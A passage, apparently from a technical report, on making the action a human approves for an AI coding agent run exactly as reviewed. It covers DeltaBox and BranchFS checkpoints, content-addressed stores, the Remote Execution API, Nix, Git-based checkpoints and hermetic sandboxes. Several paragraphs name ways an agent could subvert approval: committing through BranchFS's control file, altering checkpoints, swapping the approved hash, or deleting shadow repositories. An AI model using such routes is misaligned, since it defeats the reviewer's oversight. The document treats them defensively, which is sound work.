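A filesystem snapshot doesn't freeze the memory of programs that are already running. Suppose `build.py` passes its work to a build server that runs all day and keeps the project's settings in memory to save time. The build server reads the new `config.json` at 14:08. When the approved script starts from the snapshot at 14:20, the build server still uses the public server's address from its memory, even though the snapshot holds the right files.

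The opposite mismatch occurs when a system restores a program's memory without its files. A Python program that has already loaded an old version of `lib.py` may then read data files written for the new one. To prevent both mismatches, a system has to save the files and the memory at the same point and restore them together.

### DeltaBox

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox that does this quickly enough to use after every action. The sandbox is meant for search, where an agent tries several ways to solve a task and keeps returning to earlier states, and for training, where many attempts start from the same state. In the paper's tests, one step changed on average about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process memory, so the sandbox saves only the changes.

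DeltaBox stores files in layers, like an overlay filesystem. To make a checkpoint, it makes the current writable layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer on top. To roll back, it restores the layers recorded for that checkpoint and adds a new writable layer above them. A standard overlay can't do this while it is in use, because Linux fixes its layers when it mounts the overlay. Changing them would mean closing every open file and restarting the agent's process, which took between 0.4 and 17 seconds in the DeltaBox workloads. DeltaBox's modified overlay switches layers in about 0.2 milliseconds or less and leaves the process running.

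Without separate handling, a program that already has a file open could keep writing to a layer that should be frozen. The kernel therefore numbers each layer switch and records, for each file, the number that was current when it last located the file's data. If that number is out of date when a program uses the open file, the kernel looks up the file again. Reads can continue from a frozen layer, but before a write, the kernel copies the data to the new writable layer. XFS lets the two copies share unchanged blocks, so only the changed 4 KB blocks take up new space.

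Rolling back is also difficult when a program has a file open that did not exist at the earlier checkpoint. DeltaBox lets the program keep using a nameless copy, so the file doesn't reappear in the project.

To checkpoint memory, DeltaBox uses fork, a Unix operation by which a process duplicates itself. The two processes share memory by copy-on-write. DeltaBox immediately suspends the duplicate and keeps it as a template. To restore the checkpoint, it stops the current process, switches the file layers and forks the template. The new process continues from the instruction just after the checkpoint. Restoring is fast because the fork copies only the tables that record where the memory is, not the memory itself.

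A fork copies only one thread, a single line of execution within a process. If other threads or child processes are still running, DeltaBox doesn't use a template. Instead, it uses CRIU, a tool that saves running processes to disk, and writes this fuller record in the background. DeltaBox also keeps connections to the language model in a separate process, because a forked copy of a live connection wouldn't work properly.

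DeltaBox keeps files and memory consistent by capturing both only after the agent's process has finished an action and is waiting for the next command. It makes the checkpoint available for restoring as the last step, so a crash partway through can't leave a usable checkpoint with only part of the state. After a restore, the process gets no command until both the files and the memory are ready.

Dong and colleagues tested the system on recorded attempts to repair real software from the SWE-bench benchmark. A checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds of work on average, and a restore took 1.86. When DeltaBox had already discarded the template, restoring from the CRIU record took 9.29 milliseconds. The agent didn't have to wait for checkpoints at all, since they ran while it was waiting for the language model. The researchers compared DeltaBox with eight alternatives. The table leaves out one of them,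 DSec, a platform for training agents that can't roll back a running sandbox:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Files | Running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 100 ms to 1 s | 100 ms to 1 s | Yes | No |
| Folder copy | 100 ms to 10 s | 100 ms to 10 s | Yes | No |
| Docker commit and restart | 50 ms to 10 s | 1 to 10 s | Yes | No |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 10 to 100 ms | 10 ms to 1 s | Yes | No |
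| Firecracker virtual machine | 200 ms to 2 s | 120 to 700 ms | No | Yes |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms | Yes | Yes |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Yes | Yes |

The last three rows are averages from the researchers' own tests, and the others are typical ranges. A Git worktree is a second working directory for the same project. It normally starts from a saved version, so it would lack any fix the agent had not yet committed and any files that Git ignores. Docker's commit command saves a container's changed files as a new layer. CubeSandbox and E2B are agent sandboxes that run each agent in a virtual machine. Firecracker is the software that runs such machines, and its own snapshots need a separate copy of the disk.

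In a search that saves and restores constantly, those operations took up 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, but only 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on one approval won't notice whether the capture took ten milliseconds or a second. Speed matters more if the harness captures the project before every request, because 300 requests in a session would add more than five minutes of pauses at E2B's average, compared with about three seconds at DeltaBox's.

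The Btrfs row is the most relevant to `deploy.sh`. A 10 to 100 millisecond snapshot is fast enough, and there is little memory to restore because the script starts new programs. DeltaBox would help more with an action that continues inside a running program, such as a Python session where the agent has already loaded data.

DeltaBox's checkpoints cover the task's files and the agent's process, but files outside the task's directory remain shared. In the example, the action reads `.curlrc`, which could therefore still change after approval. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't undo changes on other machines. Dong and colleagues note that undoing changes such as writes to a remote database needs support from the remote service.

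### BranchFS

DeltaBox needs a modified part of the Linux kernel. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a simpler system that saves only files but runs as an ordinary program without root rights. It gives an agent one or more branches, which are copy-on-write versions of a directory. The agent can try a different solution in each branch and commit the one that works, which applies its changes to the parent directory.

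Each branch in BranchFS begins as an empty directory. When a program first changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into that directory. It looks for other files in the parent branches and then in the original directory. It marks deleted files so that the original versions stay hidden.

Creating a branch in BranchFS took 292 microseconds for a directory of 100 files and 310 microseconds for one of 10,000, and stayed below 350 microseconds in every test. Committing took longer for larger changes because BranchFS has to copy the changed files to the parent. It took 317 microseconds for 1 KB of changes, 514 microseconds for 100 KB and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. Each figure is the median of ten trials.

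Reading files is slower because requests pass through the BranchFS program. In its ordinary mode, BranchFS read a large file at 19% of normal speed. A mode that lets Linux read unchanged files directly raised this to 82%. BranchFS also does not force data onto the disk until a branch commits, so a crash while a branch waits twenty minutes for a person's approval could destroy its changes.

The parent directory stays read-only while any branch exists. This prevents conflicts when a branch commits and keeps the files a branch inherits from changing. But it also effectively locks the original, so if the colleague works in the parent directory through BranchFS, the save at 14:08 fails. BranchFS can refuse only writes that go through it, so a program with another path to the original directory could still change `config.json`, and the branch would probably read the new version.

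Wang and Zheng report that a symbolic link with an absolute path to a file outside the branch still opens the live file. They propose a new Linux system call that would isolate each branch's processes from those in other branches, but had not yet built it.

### Adapting DeltaBox and BranchFS to approvals

Both systems were designed for search and rollback, where the same software decides which version to keep, usually within seconds. An approval system would have to take a checkpoint before each prompt and store its identifier with the request. The identifier only locates the files, so the system should also store a hash of their contents and check it before the action runs.

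The agent must not control the checkpoint. BranchFS accepts commands to commit or discard a branch through a special file inside the filesystem, so an agent that can write to that file can commit its changes without waiting for the reviewer. *Sandlock* can use BranchFS for storage and issues these commands itself, at the start and end of a run. An approval system would likewise reserve them for the harness. DeltaBox manages its checkpoints with a program inside the same virtual machine as the agent, so an agent that gained root access there might be able to alter them. Keeping the approved copy outside the virtual machine would avoid this.

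To save space, DeltaBox can automatically delete checkpoints that its search can no longer return to. The search might abandon a line of work while the reviewer is still considering a request from it, so the system would also need a rule to keep the request's checkpoint until the reviewer answers or the request expires.

Rolling back would also be the wrong way to run an approved action if the agent has continued with other work. When DeltaBox restores a checkpoint, it stops the agent's current process and replaces its files, so the work since 14:00 would disappear from the agent's view. DeltaBox's training feature fits better because it starts a separate process from a checkpoint, with its own writable layer, and leaves the original alone. In the tests, this took 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per new process.

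In BranchFS, committing one branch invalidates all its siblings, because they started from a version of the parent that is now out of date. This suits a search that keeps only one result, but if two agents have each asked to deploy a different fix, approving one would cancel the other. An approval system could avoid both this problem and the read-only parent by taking a separate filesystem snapshot for each request and creating the branch from that.

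## Storing inputs under the hash of their contents

A harness that uses a filesystem snapshot has to record both the snapshot's name and a hash of its contents. A content-addressed store combines the two by using the cryptographic hash of each item's bytes as the item's name. The harness can then request an exact version of `config.json` from any machine that has it, and check the bytes it receives against the hash.

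### Storing and fetching by hash

Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256. The harness freezes a file and later reads it back as follows:

1. It reads the file's bytes, b, and computes h = H(b).
2. If the store already has an item named h, the harness does nothing more. Otherwise it writes b to the store under the name h.
3. It keeps h in the approval record.
4. After approval, it asks the store for h, receives some bytes b′, and computes H(b′). If the result equals h, it uses those bytes. If not, it fails closed.

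Suppose the hash of `config.json` at 14:00 begins with a47b. When the colleague saves the public server's address to the file at 14:08, the store doesn't change. If the harness later captures the new version for another request, it stores that version under a different hash, and the file stored under a47b still contains the test server's address. Identical files have the same hash, so the store keeps one copy however many projects contain it.

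Nix's *Glossary* calls this kind of reference tamper-proof, because different data should always produce a different address. Two different files could in theory share a SHA-256 hash, but the chance of an accidental match among n files is about n²/2^257, or about 4 in 10^54 for a trillion files.

Someone who can write to the store can still damage an item. Step 4 detects the damage, but the approved version is lost unless another copy exists, so the store needs the same write protection as any other frozen copy. The harness also has to read the item into memory or a directory that only it can change, then hash and use that copy.

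### One hash for a whole directory

fs-verity builds a Merkle tree from the blocks of a single file, and a content-addressed store can build one from the files in a project. For each directory, the harness writes a listing of the names and hashes of everything in it. It stores the listing like any other item and puts the listing's own hash in the parent directory's listing. The hash of the top listing, called the root, then depends on every byte in the project.

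The table shows part of the tree for the example, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Item | Contents | Hash at 14:00 | Hash after the edit at 14:08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `deploy.sh` | The script | 3c1e | 3c1e |
| `lib.sh` | Shared functions | 91d0 | 91d0 |
| `config.json` | The upload address | a47b | e802 |
| `release/` | Names and hashes of the files in it | 5f66 | 5f66 |
| Project directory | Names and hashes of the items above | 7d29 | c013 |

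Changing one byte of `config.json` changes its hash, which changes the project's listing and therefore the root. To store the new version, the harness adds only two items, the edited file and the project's new listing. An edit to `src/net/http/client.py` would add five: the file and the listings for `http`, `net`, `src` and the project. In both cases, the new version shares everything else with the old one.

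The harness can also use the tree to quickly find what has changed since the last reviewed version. It compares the two roots and opens only the directories whose hashes differ, so it can skip a directory of 10,000 unchanged files after one comparison. Each listing is complete, so it also shows which files are absent. If someone adds a `json.py` next to `build.py`, the top listing gains an entry and the root changes.

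The harness has to write each listing in a standard form, or the same files could produce different roots. The build protocol described below requires a unique name for each entry and a fixed sort order.

### Running from the root hash

A harness that only compares hashes at t3 can detect that `config.json` has changed and refuse to run, but it no longer has the version the reviewer read. With a content-addressed store, the harness fetches the listing stored under the approved root hash, 7d29. The listing gives the hash of `config.json` as a47b, so the harness fetches the file stored under that hash. It never reads from the project directory, where the colleague saved the edit. The edit therefore cannot affect the action, and the hash check guards only against damage to the stored copy.

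The root hash must be stored where the agent can't write. If the agent could replace 7d29 with c013 in the approval record, every later check would succeed and the action would use the public server's address. In the example, the system has to protect 32 bytes in the record instead of watching 40,000 files.

A root hash computed from a live directory can still cover a mix of old and new files, so the harness should hash the files in a filesystem snapshot.

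### The Remote Execution API

Build tools already run commands this way. Google's Bazel divides a build into thousands of commands and can use the Remote Execution API to send them to other machines, called workers. Workers have no access to the developer's files, so each request has to identify everything the command needs. Buck, another build tool, uses the same kinds of messages.

The central message is the Action, which the protocol's documentation on pkg.go.dev (2024) defines as all the information needed to reproduce an execution. It refers to other items by digest, meaning a hash together with a size in bytes. The server must reject a digest if the size is wrong, even if the hash is right. An Action has six fields:

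| Field | What it holds | Use in an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Command digest | The digest of a separate message with the arguments, environment variables, working directory and expected outputs | Fixes the command in the prompt and its settings |
| Input root digest | The root of a Merkle tree of the input files | Fixes the project's files |
| Timeout | How long the command may run | Limits the approved run |
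| Do not cache | Whether the server may keep and reuse the result | Has to be switched on for a deployment |
| Salt | Optional extra bytes that separate otherwise identical Actions | Can hold the number of the approval request |
| Platform | Requirements for the worker | Can specify the operating system and installed programs |

The Action is also an item in the store, so it has its own digest, which covers the command, its settings and every input file. Bazel's *remote protocol.proto*, an early version of the protocol, requires the message to include everything that should affect the result and nothing else, because the server uses the Action's digest to look up earlier results. An approval record needs the same rule, since anything outside the digest can change without invalidating the approval.

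Even two Actions that differ only in their timeouts have different digests, so a server can't satisfy a request for a ten-second run with the saved result of a ten-minute one. The timeout covers only the run, not the time a request spends waiting, so an approval system needs a separate expiry date.

### Approving an Action for deploy.sh

The protocol has no step for human review, but a harness can add one between the upload and the execution:

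1. Just before 14:00, the harness takes a snapshot of the project. It hashes the files and directories in the snapshot and writes the Command and the Action.
2. It sends the server the digests of all these items in a request called FindMissingBlobs. The server replies with the ones it doesn't have.
3. The harness uploads only those. The server checks each upload against its digest and rejects any that don't match.
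4. At 14:00 the harness shows a prompt built from the stored items and records the Action's digest.
5. At 14:02 the reviewer asks to see `config.json`, and the harness fetches it from the store by digest.
6. At 14:20 the reviewer approves. The harness sends an Execute request that contains the Action's digest.
7. A worker fetches the Action, the Command, the listings and the files. It rebuilds the project in a directory of its own and runs `sh ./deploy.sh` there.
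8. The server returns the exit code, the printed output and the files the Command listed as outputs. It discards any other files the script created.

Build tools also store inputs before running an action, but they don't pause for approval. According to Rust Digger's *remote execution.proto*, a copy of the remote execution protocol's definition, a client must upload all the inputs, the Command and the Action before it calls Execute.

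In the example, the first request uploads up to 4 GiB. If colleagues make thirty edits before the next request, the harness uploads at most thirty changed files and the listings above them. It still sends the list of 40,000 digests, which is about 3 million bytes because the protocol writes each hash as 64 characters.

The approval gateway ASU stores a record that covers the tool call but not the files named in the call. Adding the Action's digest to that record would also close this gap, because the user's signature would then cover `config.json` and every other file in the tree.

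#### When an item is missing

The store may delete an item while a request waits, and execution then fails. According to the copy of the protocol's text on Hackage, the archive of Haskell packages, the server should list the digest of each missing item. The harness can safely upload the item again from any source, even the live project, because a changed file wouldn't match the digest.

GetTree, the protocol's request for a whole directory tree, returns only the parts the server has. A harness that builds the reviewer's prompt from an incomplete reply could hide a directory, so it should first check that every listing mentioned in the tree has arrived.

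#### When the server reuses a result

A server can normally save the result of an Action and return it when someone requests the same Action again. This is useful for compiling code, where running the command twice only wastes time. But suppose someone deploys on Monday, another person puts a different version on the test server on Tuesday, and the reviewer approves Monday's version again on Wednesday. If the inputs and settings are identical, the Action has the same digest as on Monday, so the server could return Monday's success message without uploading anything.

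Switching on "do not cache" prevents this and also stops the server from merging identical requests that arrive at the same time. Adding a request number to the salt would give each approval its own digest, but the harness would still have to mark the approval as used so that nobody could run it twice.

### Inputs that the Action's digest leaves open

The digest covers the files in the input tree, but `sh`, `python3` and the system's libraries may come from the worker. According to pkg.go.dev, these programs and libraries depend on the implementation of the protocol unless the request specifies otherwise. The server may choose any worker that meets the platform requirements, and the client must ensure that all such workers give the same result. If the requirement is a container image with a label such as "latest", an administrator could replace the image without changing the digest. The harness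 should identify the image by its own hash or put the programs in the input tree.

Environment variables can also make what runs differ from what was reviewed, because the worker can add its own defaults for any variable the Command doesn't set. If the Command doesn't set `PATH`, the protocol doesn't define how the worker finds `sh`. The harness should therefore set `PATH` and every other variable the action depends on, even when the usual value would work.

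Some servers accept symbolic links with absolute paths, which can point to a file on the worker outside the input tree. The Action's digest covers the link but not that file, so the harness should replace the link with a copy of the file or refuse the request.

The protocol allows the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. An attacker could prepare a harmless `lib.sh` and a harmful one that match, let the reviewer read the harmless version, and later supply the harmful one. The protocol also allows Murmur3, which isn't a cryptographic hash. An approval system should accept only functions without these weaknesses, such as SHA-256.

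### Names in the Nix store

The package manager Nix keeps each program and its supporting files in a store directory. A typical name is `q06x3jll2yfzckz2bzqak089p43ixkkq-firefox-33.1`, whose first 32 characters represent a 20-byte hash. Several versions of a program can exist side by side, and each program refers to the exact versions of the libraries it needs.

Nix computes most of these names from a derivation, a recipe that lists the sources, tools and commands for building a package, rather than from the bytes of the item. This method is called input addressing. As Nix's *Input-addressing derivation outputs* explains, two items with the same contents have different names if different recipes produced them. Two machines can also follow the same recipe and store different bytes under the same name, for example if the build puts the current time in its output.

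According to Nix's *Content-Addressing Store Objects*, Nix computes an item's content-addressed name from its files, its references to other store items, the location of the store and the item's readable name. How or when someone made the item doesn't affect the name.

An approval record needs to identify files by the hash of their contents. Suppose a reviewer approves the upload of a finished build, and the record identifies that build only by its recipe. A faulty or malicious build machine could produce something else from the same recipe, and the record would still match. The Remote Execution API identifies files by their contents but looks up saved results by the Action that produced them. An approval of a saved result should therefore record the digest of the output files as well as that of the Action.

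#### Downloads with a declared hash

Nix also uses hashes to control inputs that come from the network. Ordinary builds have no network access, but a fixed-output build, typically a download, is allowed access because it must declare the hash of its result in advance. If the result doesn't match, the build fails. Nix's *Content-addressing derivation outputs* describes this as "carefully controlled impurity", because whatever happens during the download, later steps can receive only the expected bytes.

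A harness could do the same with the component that `build.py` downloads. It would fetch the file before the prompt appears, add it to the input tree, and have `build.py` read that copy. If it has to download the file after approval, it can put the expected hash in the record and stop if the file doesn't match. Both methods work only for data the harness can identify in advance, so they can't freeze the reply to a query such as which version is currently on the public server.

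An item can be in the store without having passed a check. When a download fails its hash check, current versions of Nix still keep the file as a valid store item, under the name that matches its actual contents, but refuse to treat it as the result of that download. If the declared hash was mistyped, the user can correct it without downloading the file again. An approval system's store may likewise hold rejected scripts, so the system should run only what an approval record identifies.

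Nix can also name the results of ordinary builds by their contents without a declared hash, but this feature is still experimental.

### A stored item that could still change

CVE-2024-27297, a flaw that Nix's developers disclosed in 2024, let someone change a fixed-output item after Nix had checked its hash. A build could open its output file for writing and pass the open descriptor to a program outside the sandbox. When the build finished, Nix hashed the file and registered it as "valid" and immutable, according to MITRE's *CVE-2024-27297*, but the other program could still write to it through the descriptor. *Fix CVE-2024-27297 (GHSA-2ffj-w4mj-pg37)*, from Lix, a project based on Nix's code, classifies this as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. An attacker could use it to put a backdoor in the source code of a widely used program such as Bash, and anything built from that source would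 contain the backdoor.

Nix computed the hash correctly, but an untrusted program could still write to the file afterward. Gagarin and Hufschmitt, in *Copy the output of fixed-output derivations before registering them*, fixed this by registering a fresh copy to which no build process has an open descriptor. Guix, a package manager that shares some of Nix's older code, had the same flaw and adopted the same fix. According to GNU Guix's *Fixed-Output Derivation Sandbox Bypass (CVE-2024-27297)*, the extra copying may slow builds that produce many files.

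Nix created a new problem by putting the temporary copy inside the directory tree that the build could write to. A build could leave a symbolic link there, and Nix, usually running with administrator rights, would follow the link and overwrite whatever file it pointed to. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-39860*, this let anyone permitted to submit builds on a shared machine take full control of it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39860 nix* (2026) dates its report to 8 April 2026. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2.34.5 and in six older release lines.

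A harness should therefore create its copies in a directory the agent has never been able to write to, and check the hash whenever it reads an item. Programs open files in the Nix and Guix stores without hashing them first. Guix has a command that checks the whole store and would find an item altered through this flaw, but it can take a long time and only works when someone runs it.

### Shadow Git checkpoints in agent tools

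Many agent tools already include a content-addressed store. Git names each version of a file by its hash and represents directories as a Merkle tree, and several tools use it to save checkpoints of a project's state as the agent works. They keep these checkpoints in a shadow repository, separate from the project's own Git history, so the user can undo the agent's changes without affecting the team's commits.

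The tools save at different times. Docker's *Snapshots* describes captures at the start and end of each turn, meaning one round of the model's work. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, makes a checkpoint when the user approves a tool that changes files, according to *Checkpointing*. Nous Research's agent program, Hermes, saves the project before it edits a file or runs one of a set of destructive commands, according to *Checkpoints and /rollback*. Cline's *Checkpoints* says that this coding agent, which runs inside an editor, saves after every tool use.

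| Tool | When it saves | What the documentation lists as left out | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Agent | Start and end of a turn | Files that Git ignores, new files over 2 MiB | No |
| Gemini CLI | When the user approves a file change | Nothing | No |
| Hermes Agent | Before file edits and listed commands, at most once per directory in a turn | Files over 10 MB, directories such as `node_modules/`, projects with more than 50,000 files | No |
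| Cline | After each tool use | Nothing | Yes |

None of these tools' documentation describes running an approved action from the saved copy. The checkpoint lets the user undo changes afterwards, but the action reads and changes the live files. In the example, a Gemini CLI checkpoint made on approval at 14:20 would already contain the public server's address. Hermes wouldn't make a checkpoint, because `sh ./deploy.sh` is not among its listed commands. Docker Agent would have saved the right `config.json` at the start of the turn, but the script would still read the live one.

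Gemini CLI comes close to storing a complete frozen action. Its checkpoint holds the project's files, the conversation and the exact tool call. When the user restores the checkpoint, Gemini CLI puts the files back and shows the original approval prompt again, but the files can still change before the user answers it.

An undo system can reasonably skip large or ignored files and carry on if a checkpoint fails. Hermes runs the tool even if it couldn't save the project first, whereas an approval system would have to refuse. Skipping ignored files is also a bigger problem for approvals, because teams often have Git ignore settings files that contain passwords. If `config.json` were one of these, Docker Agent's snapshot would lack the one file that changed. Anthropic's checkpoints for Claude Code normally leave out edits that people make outside the session, which would include the colleague's.

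An agent may also be able to tamper with the checkpoints. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps its history in an ordinary directory, which an agent can delete or overwrite. By default, Docker Agent, Gemini CLI and Hermes keep their shadow repositories in the user's home directory, where an unsandboxed agent with the user's privileges can normally write. OpenCode, another coding agent with Git-based snapshots, describes them as "a convenience, not a transaction or backup".

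Checkpoints can reduce review. Cline presents them as a way to let the agent work without careful approval of each change, since the user can roll back mistakes. That is reasonable for edits to source files, but `deploy.sh` affects a server, and a local checkpoint can't undo those effects.

Developers could adapt these stores for approvals without replacing Git. The harness would save the project, including ignored and large files, before showing the prompt, and refuse to continue if the save failed. It would keep the repository under an account the agent can't use and record the root hash with the request. After approval, it would write that version of the project to a new directory and run the command there. It would also have to turn off Git's optional conversions, such as changes to line endings, so that the restored files matched the saved ones byte for byte.

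## Running the action where only the frozen inputs are visible

An action that runs from a frozen copy of the project can still read live files outside that copy, such as `python3` or `.curlrc`. If `build.py` contains the full path `/home/ana/project/config.json`, it reads the live file instead of the frozen one. A download fetches whatever the server offers when it runs at 14:20.

Hermetic execution prevents this by letting a program read only its declared inputs. The idea comes from build tools. According to Bazel's documentation, software installed on the machine has no effect on a hermetic build, because the build tool manages its own copies of compilers and libraries at specific versions. For approvals, a further benefit is that an action with an incomplete input list usually fails with an error instead of reading a file that nobody froze.

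### A sandbox for deploy.sh

Linux can give a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other processes on the machine. These private views are called namespaces. Claude Code's optional sandbox for shell commands uses a program called bubblewrap to set them up on Linux, according to Anthropic's documentation, though it gives commands the live project. For an approved action, the harness would build the view from frozen inputs:

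1. It starts a process whose file view is empty, with no `/home` and no `/usr`.
2. It mounts the frozen project read-only at `/home/ana/project`, the path of the live one.
3. It mounts frozen copies of `sh`, `python3`, `curl`, their libraries and the security certificates at their usual paths, also read-only. It identifies each by hash, since the name `python3` can refer to many versions.
4. It clears the environment variables and sets only the recorded ones. The home directory contains the frozen `.curlrc` and nothing else.
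5. It adds an empty writable layer over the project, so that `build.py` can write to `release/`, and an empty temporary directory.
6. It hides all other processes and closes every file descriptor that the action doesn't need.
7. It gives the process a network with no connections, apart from a relay to the test server's recorded address.
8. It sets a fixed date if the action needs one, gives up its own special privileges, and runs `sh ./deploy.sh`.

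If any step fails, the harness doesn't run the action. Otherwise, the full path in `build.py` now leads to the version of `config.json` that the reviewer read, and the script needs no changes.

Step 6 matters because a process can use an open descriptor even if the file has no name in the process's view of the filesystem. Rashidi describes a 2024 flaw in runc in which a leaked descriptor for a directory on the host let a container reach the host's files. As long as the sandbox contains no connection to the build server that kept the edited settings in memory, the action can't contact that server either. `build.py` then has to do the work itself from the frozen files or stop with an error.

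#### Pinning the upload address

`deploy.sh` needs network access, but only to the test server. Just before 14:00, the harness looks up the server's name, records its IP address and shows both in the prompt. At 14:20, the relay connects only to that address. Even if the script read the edited `config.json`, it couldn't reach a public server at a different address.

The harness can get the destination from a trial run without a network by logging the name the script tries to reach. If the test server moves to a new address while the request waits, the upload fails and the reviewer has to approve it again. Large online services change addresses often, so it may be more practical to fix the name and have `curl` check the server's certificate. Neither method fixes what the server sends back or limits what the script uploads.

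#### Setting the date

Linux namespaces can't change the ordinary date and time that a program reads. The harness could load a substitute library that returns a fixed time, but, like library-based tracing, this would miss programs that call the kernel directly. The harness could also run the action in a virtual machine with its own clock.

Stopping the clock at 14:00 can cause new errors. At 14:20 the action would accept a certificate that had expired at 14:10, and some servers reject signed requests whose timestamps are off by more than a few minutes. Many build tools take the date they put in their output from the environment variable `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` if it is set, so the harness can set it for the version number and leave the real clock for everything else.

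### The first missing tool

The first run in such a sandbox will probably fail. Suppose `read_setting`, the function in `lib.sh` that reads the upload address, calls `jq`, a small program for extracting values from settings files. `jq` is installed in `/usr/local/bin`, but nobody put it on the list, so the shell in the sandbox reports that it can't find it. The error reveals an input that could have changed without anyone noticing.

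Bazel users see the same error. VirtusLab's *3.2.6 Hermeticity Settings* compares the default `PATH` in Bazel 9.3.1, which includes `/usr/local/bin`, with the one in a test release of version 10, which doesn't. A build step that accidentally relied on a tool from that directory now fails with a "command not found" error. VirtusLab's lasting fix is to declare the tool as an input. Restoring the old `PATH` also works, but hides the dependency again.

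The error may not stop `deploy.sh`. Unless the script is set to exit on errors, the shell leaves `target` empty, builds the product, and calls `upload` with no address. A carelessly written `upload` function might then use a default destination. The harness can reduce this risk by stopping the action when the shell looks up a program that exists on the live machine but not in the sandbox.

A missing optional file may cause no error. If `.curlrc` isn't on the list of frozen inputs, `curl` runs without any settings it contained, such as a limit on upload speed. A successful run also doesn't prove that the list is complete. VirtusLab's *5.8.2 Diagnosing Sandbox Issues* warns that an action in Bazel's sandbox may still have read parts of the machine's own file system.

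It is much better to discover a missing tool before the approval prompt than after it. If a trial run at 13:59 shows that `jq` is missing, the harness can add it to the frozen inputs before showing the request. If the error first appears at 14:20, the harness should discard the writable layer, capture `jq`, and ask for a new approval, because the reviewer approved an action that didn't include it.

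### How Bazel and Nix enforce the rule

Bazel and Nix both run each build step in a sandbox, but Bazel's ordinary sandbox is much less strict.

| | Bazel's ordinary Linux sandbox | Nix's Linux sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared files | Missing from the working directory, but readable by full path | Missing |
| Environment variables | Some build rules and settings pass on the machine's own | Only those set for the build |
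| Network | Open unless the user blocks it | Closed, except for downloads with a declared hash |
| Clock and kernel version | Visible | Visible |
| If Linux doesn't allow the sandbox | Uses a weaker one, or none | Runs without one by default |

#### Bazel

For each step, Bazel creates a directory of symbolic links to the declared files and runs the command there. On Linux, it also makes the rest of the file system read-only. This setup catches a tool that looks for an undeclared file nearby, but processes can still read any file on the machine if they know its full path, according to Bazel's documentation. *whatever happened to sandboxfs* (jmmv.dev, 2025), a retrospective by a former engineer on Google's Bazel team, explains that a program can also follow a link to the original directory and find the neighbouring files.

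The links cause a more basic problem for approvals because they point to the live source files. If the colleague edits `config.json` before the step reads it, the step gets the new version. To prevent this, the harness would have to run Bazel on a frozen copy of the project.

Bazel's *Implement Hermetic sandbox with support for hardlinks* added a stricter experimental mode that hides everything except the declared files and the directories a user has allowed. The mode replaces the symbolic links with hard links, which are additional names for the same file, so an editor that saves in place would change the file in the sandbox too. Bazel aborts the build if something writes to an input, which can catch such a change, but the approved version still doesn't run.

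Other gaps depend on how a team has set up its builds. Tweag's *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?* (2022) notes that Bazel's built-in rules for C and C++ use whatever compiler is in `PATH` by default. Rules that fetch external packages can run any code outside the sandbox. Bazel can also keep a compiler running between steps to save time, and it doesn't sandbox these processes by default. In 2022, Bazel had no sandbox on Windows.

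#### Nix

A Nix build can access only its declared dependencies, a temporary directory, private versions of system directories such as `/proc`, and any paths an administrator has added. It doesn't inherit environment variables. According to the thesis *Nix* (2026), `PATH` starts as `/path-not-set` and the home directory as `/homeless-shelter`, so a program that relies on either one fails immediately. Nix also sets the timestamps of finished files to zero.

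Nix lets downloads with a declared hash share the machine's own network instead of a private one. This also lets them communicate with programs outside the sandbox, because Linux ties one kind of local connection between programs to the network. The 2024 flaw in Nix used such a connection to pass an open file descriptor out of the sandbox. This is another reason for an approval system to fetch files in a separate process before the prompt.

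Pinning the tools works well in practice. *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024) recreated the build instructions for old collections of Nix packages on different hardware and Linux distributions, up to six years later. In each collection, at most four package definitions gave a different result, and all used features designed to read outside information.

In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 2017 to 2023 and compared them with the originals. Between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical, depending on the date of the package collection. Dates written into the output accounted for about 15% of the mismatches, and details such as the kernel version for another 1.3%. The clock and the kernel therefore still affect programs in a strict sandbox. Most of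 these differences would not change what an action does, so the figures don't measure how often a frozen action would misbehave.

The processor is another open input, because some mathematical libraries use different instructions on different processor models and can round numbers differently as a result. Random numbers and the order in which parallel tasks finish also vary. VirtusLab's *2.3.3 Non-Determinism Sources* separates non-determinism from hermeticity, which only requires the build tool to track the real inputs, so a hermetic action can still produce a different result each time.

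A hash of the inputs doesn't prove that a machine used them. *Kettle* (2026), a paper on verifying where software came from, makes this point about Nix. If `deploy.sh` runs on a remote worker, the reviewer also has to trust that worker.

#### Measured slowdowns

The best published timings for Bazel are from 2018, and most of them are modest. Bazel's *Preliminary sandboxfs support and performance results* (2018) reports the average of ten builds with and without the sandbox:

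| Build | Without sandbox | With sandbox | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazel itself, on a laptop Mac | 581 s | 621 s | 6% |
| Bazel itself, on a desktop Mac | 247 s | 265 s | 7% |
| A C++ and Go library, on Linux | 1,175 s | 1,318 s | 12% |
| An iPhone app, on a desktop Mac | 1,235 s | 4,572 s | 270% |

A developer who replied to Merino's *Preliminary sandboxfs support and performance measurements* (2018) found a similar slowdown of 13% for another Linux project. According to Bazel's current documentation, the slowdown on Linux is usually no more than a few percent.

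The engineers first blamed the iPhone result on the time it takes to create thousands of links. They built a virtual file system to avoid creating them, which cut the slowdown to 55%. But according to the 2025 retrospective, the main cause was that the sandbox prevented Apple's compilers from keeping the partial results they save on disk to speed up the next build.

Those saved files are also inputs. An approved build that reads them depends on earlier builds that the reviewer may know nothing about, and anyone who can alter the files can alter what the build produces. The harness could include the files in the frozen copy, or leave them out and accept a slower build. A 12% slowdown would add about 22 seconds to a three-minute run of `build.py`.

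### Sandlock's rules and supervisor

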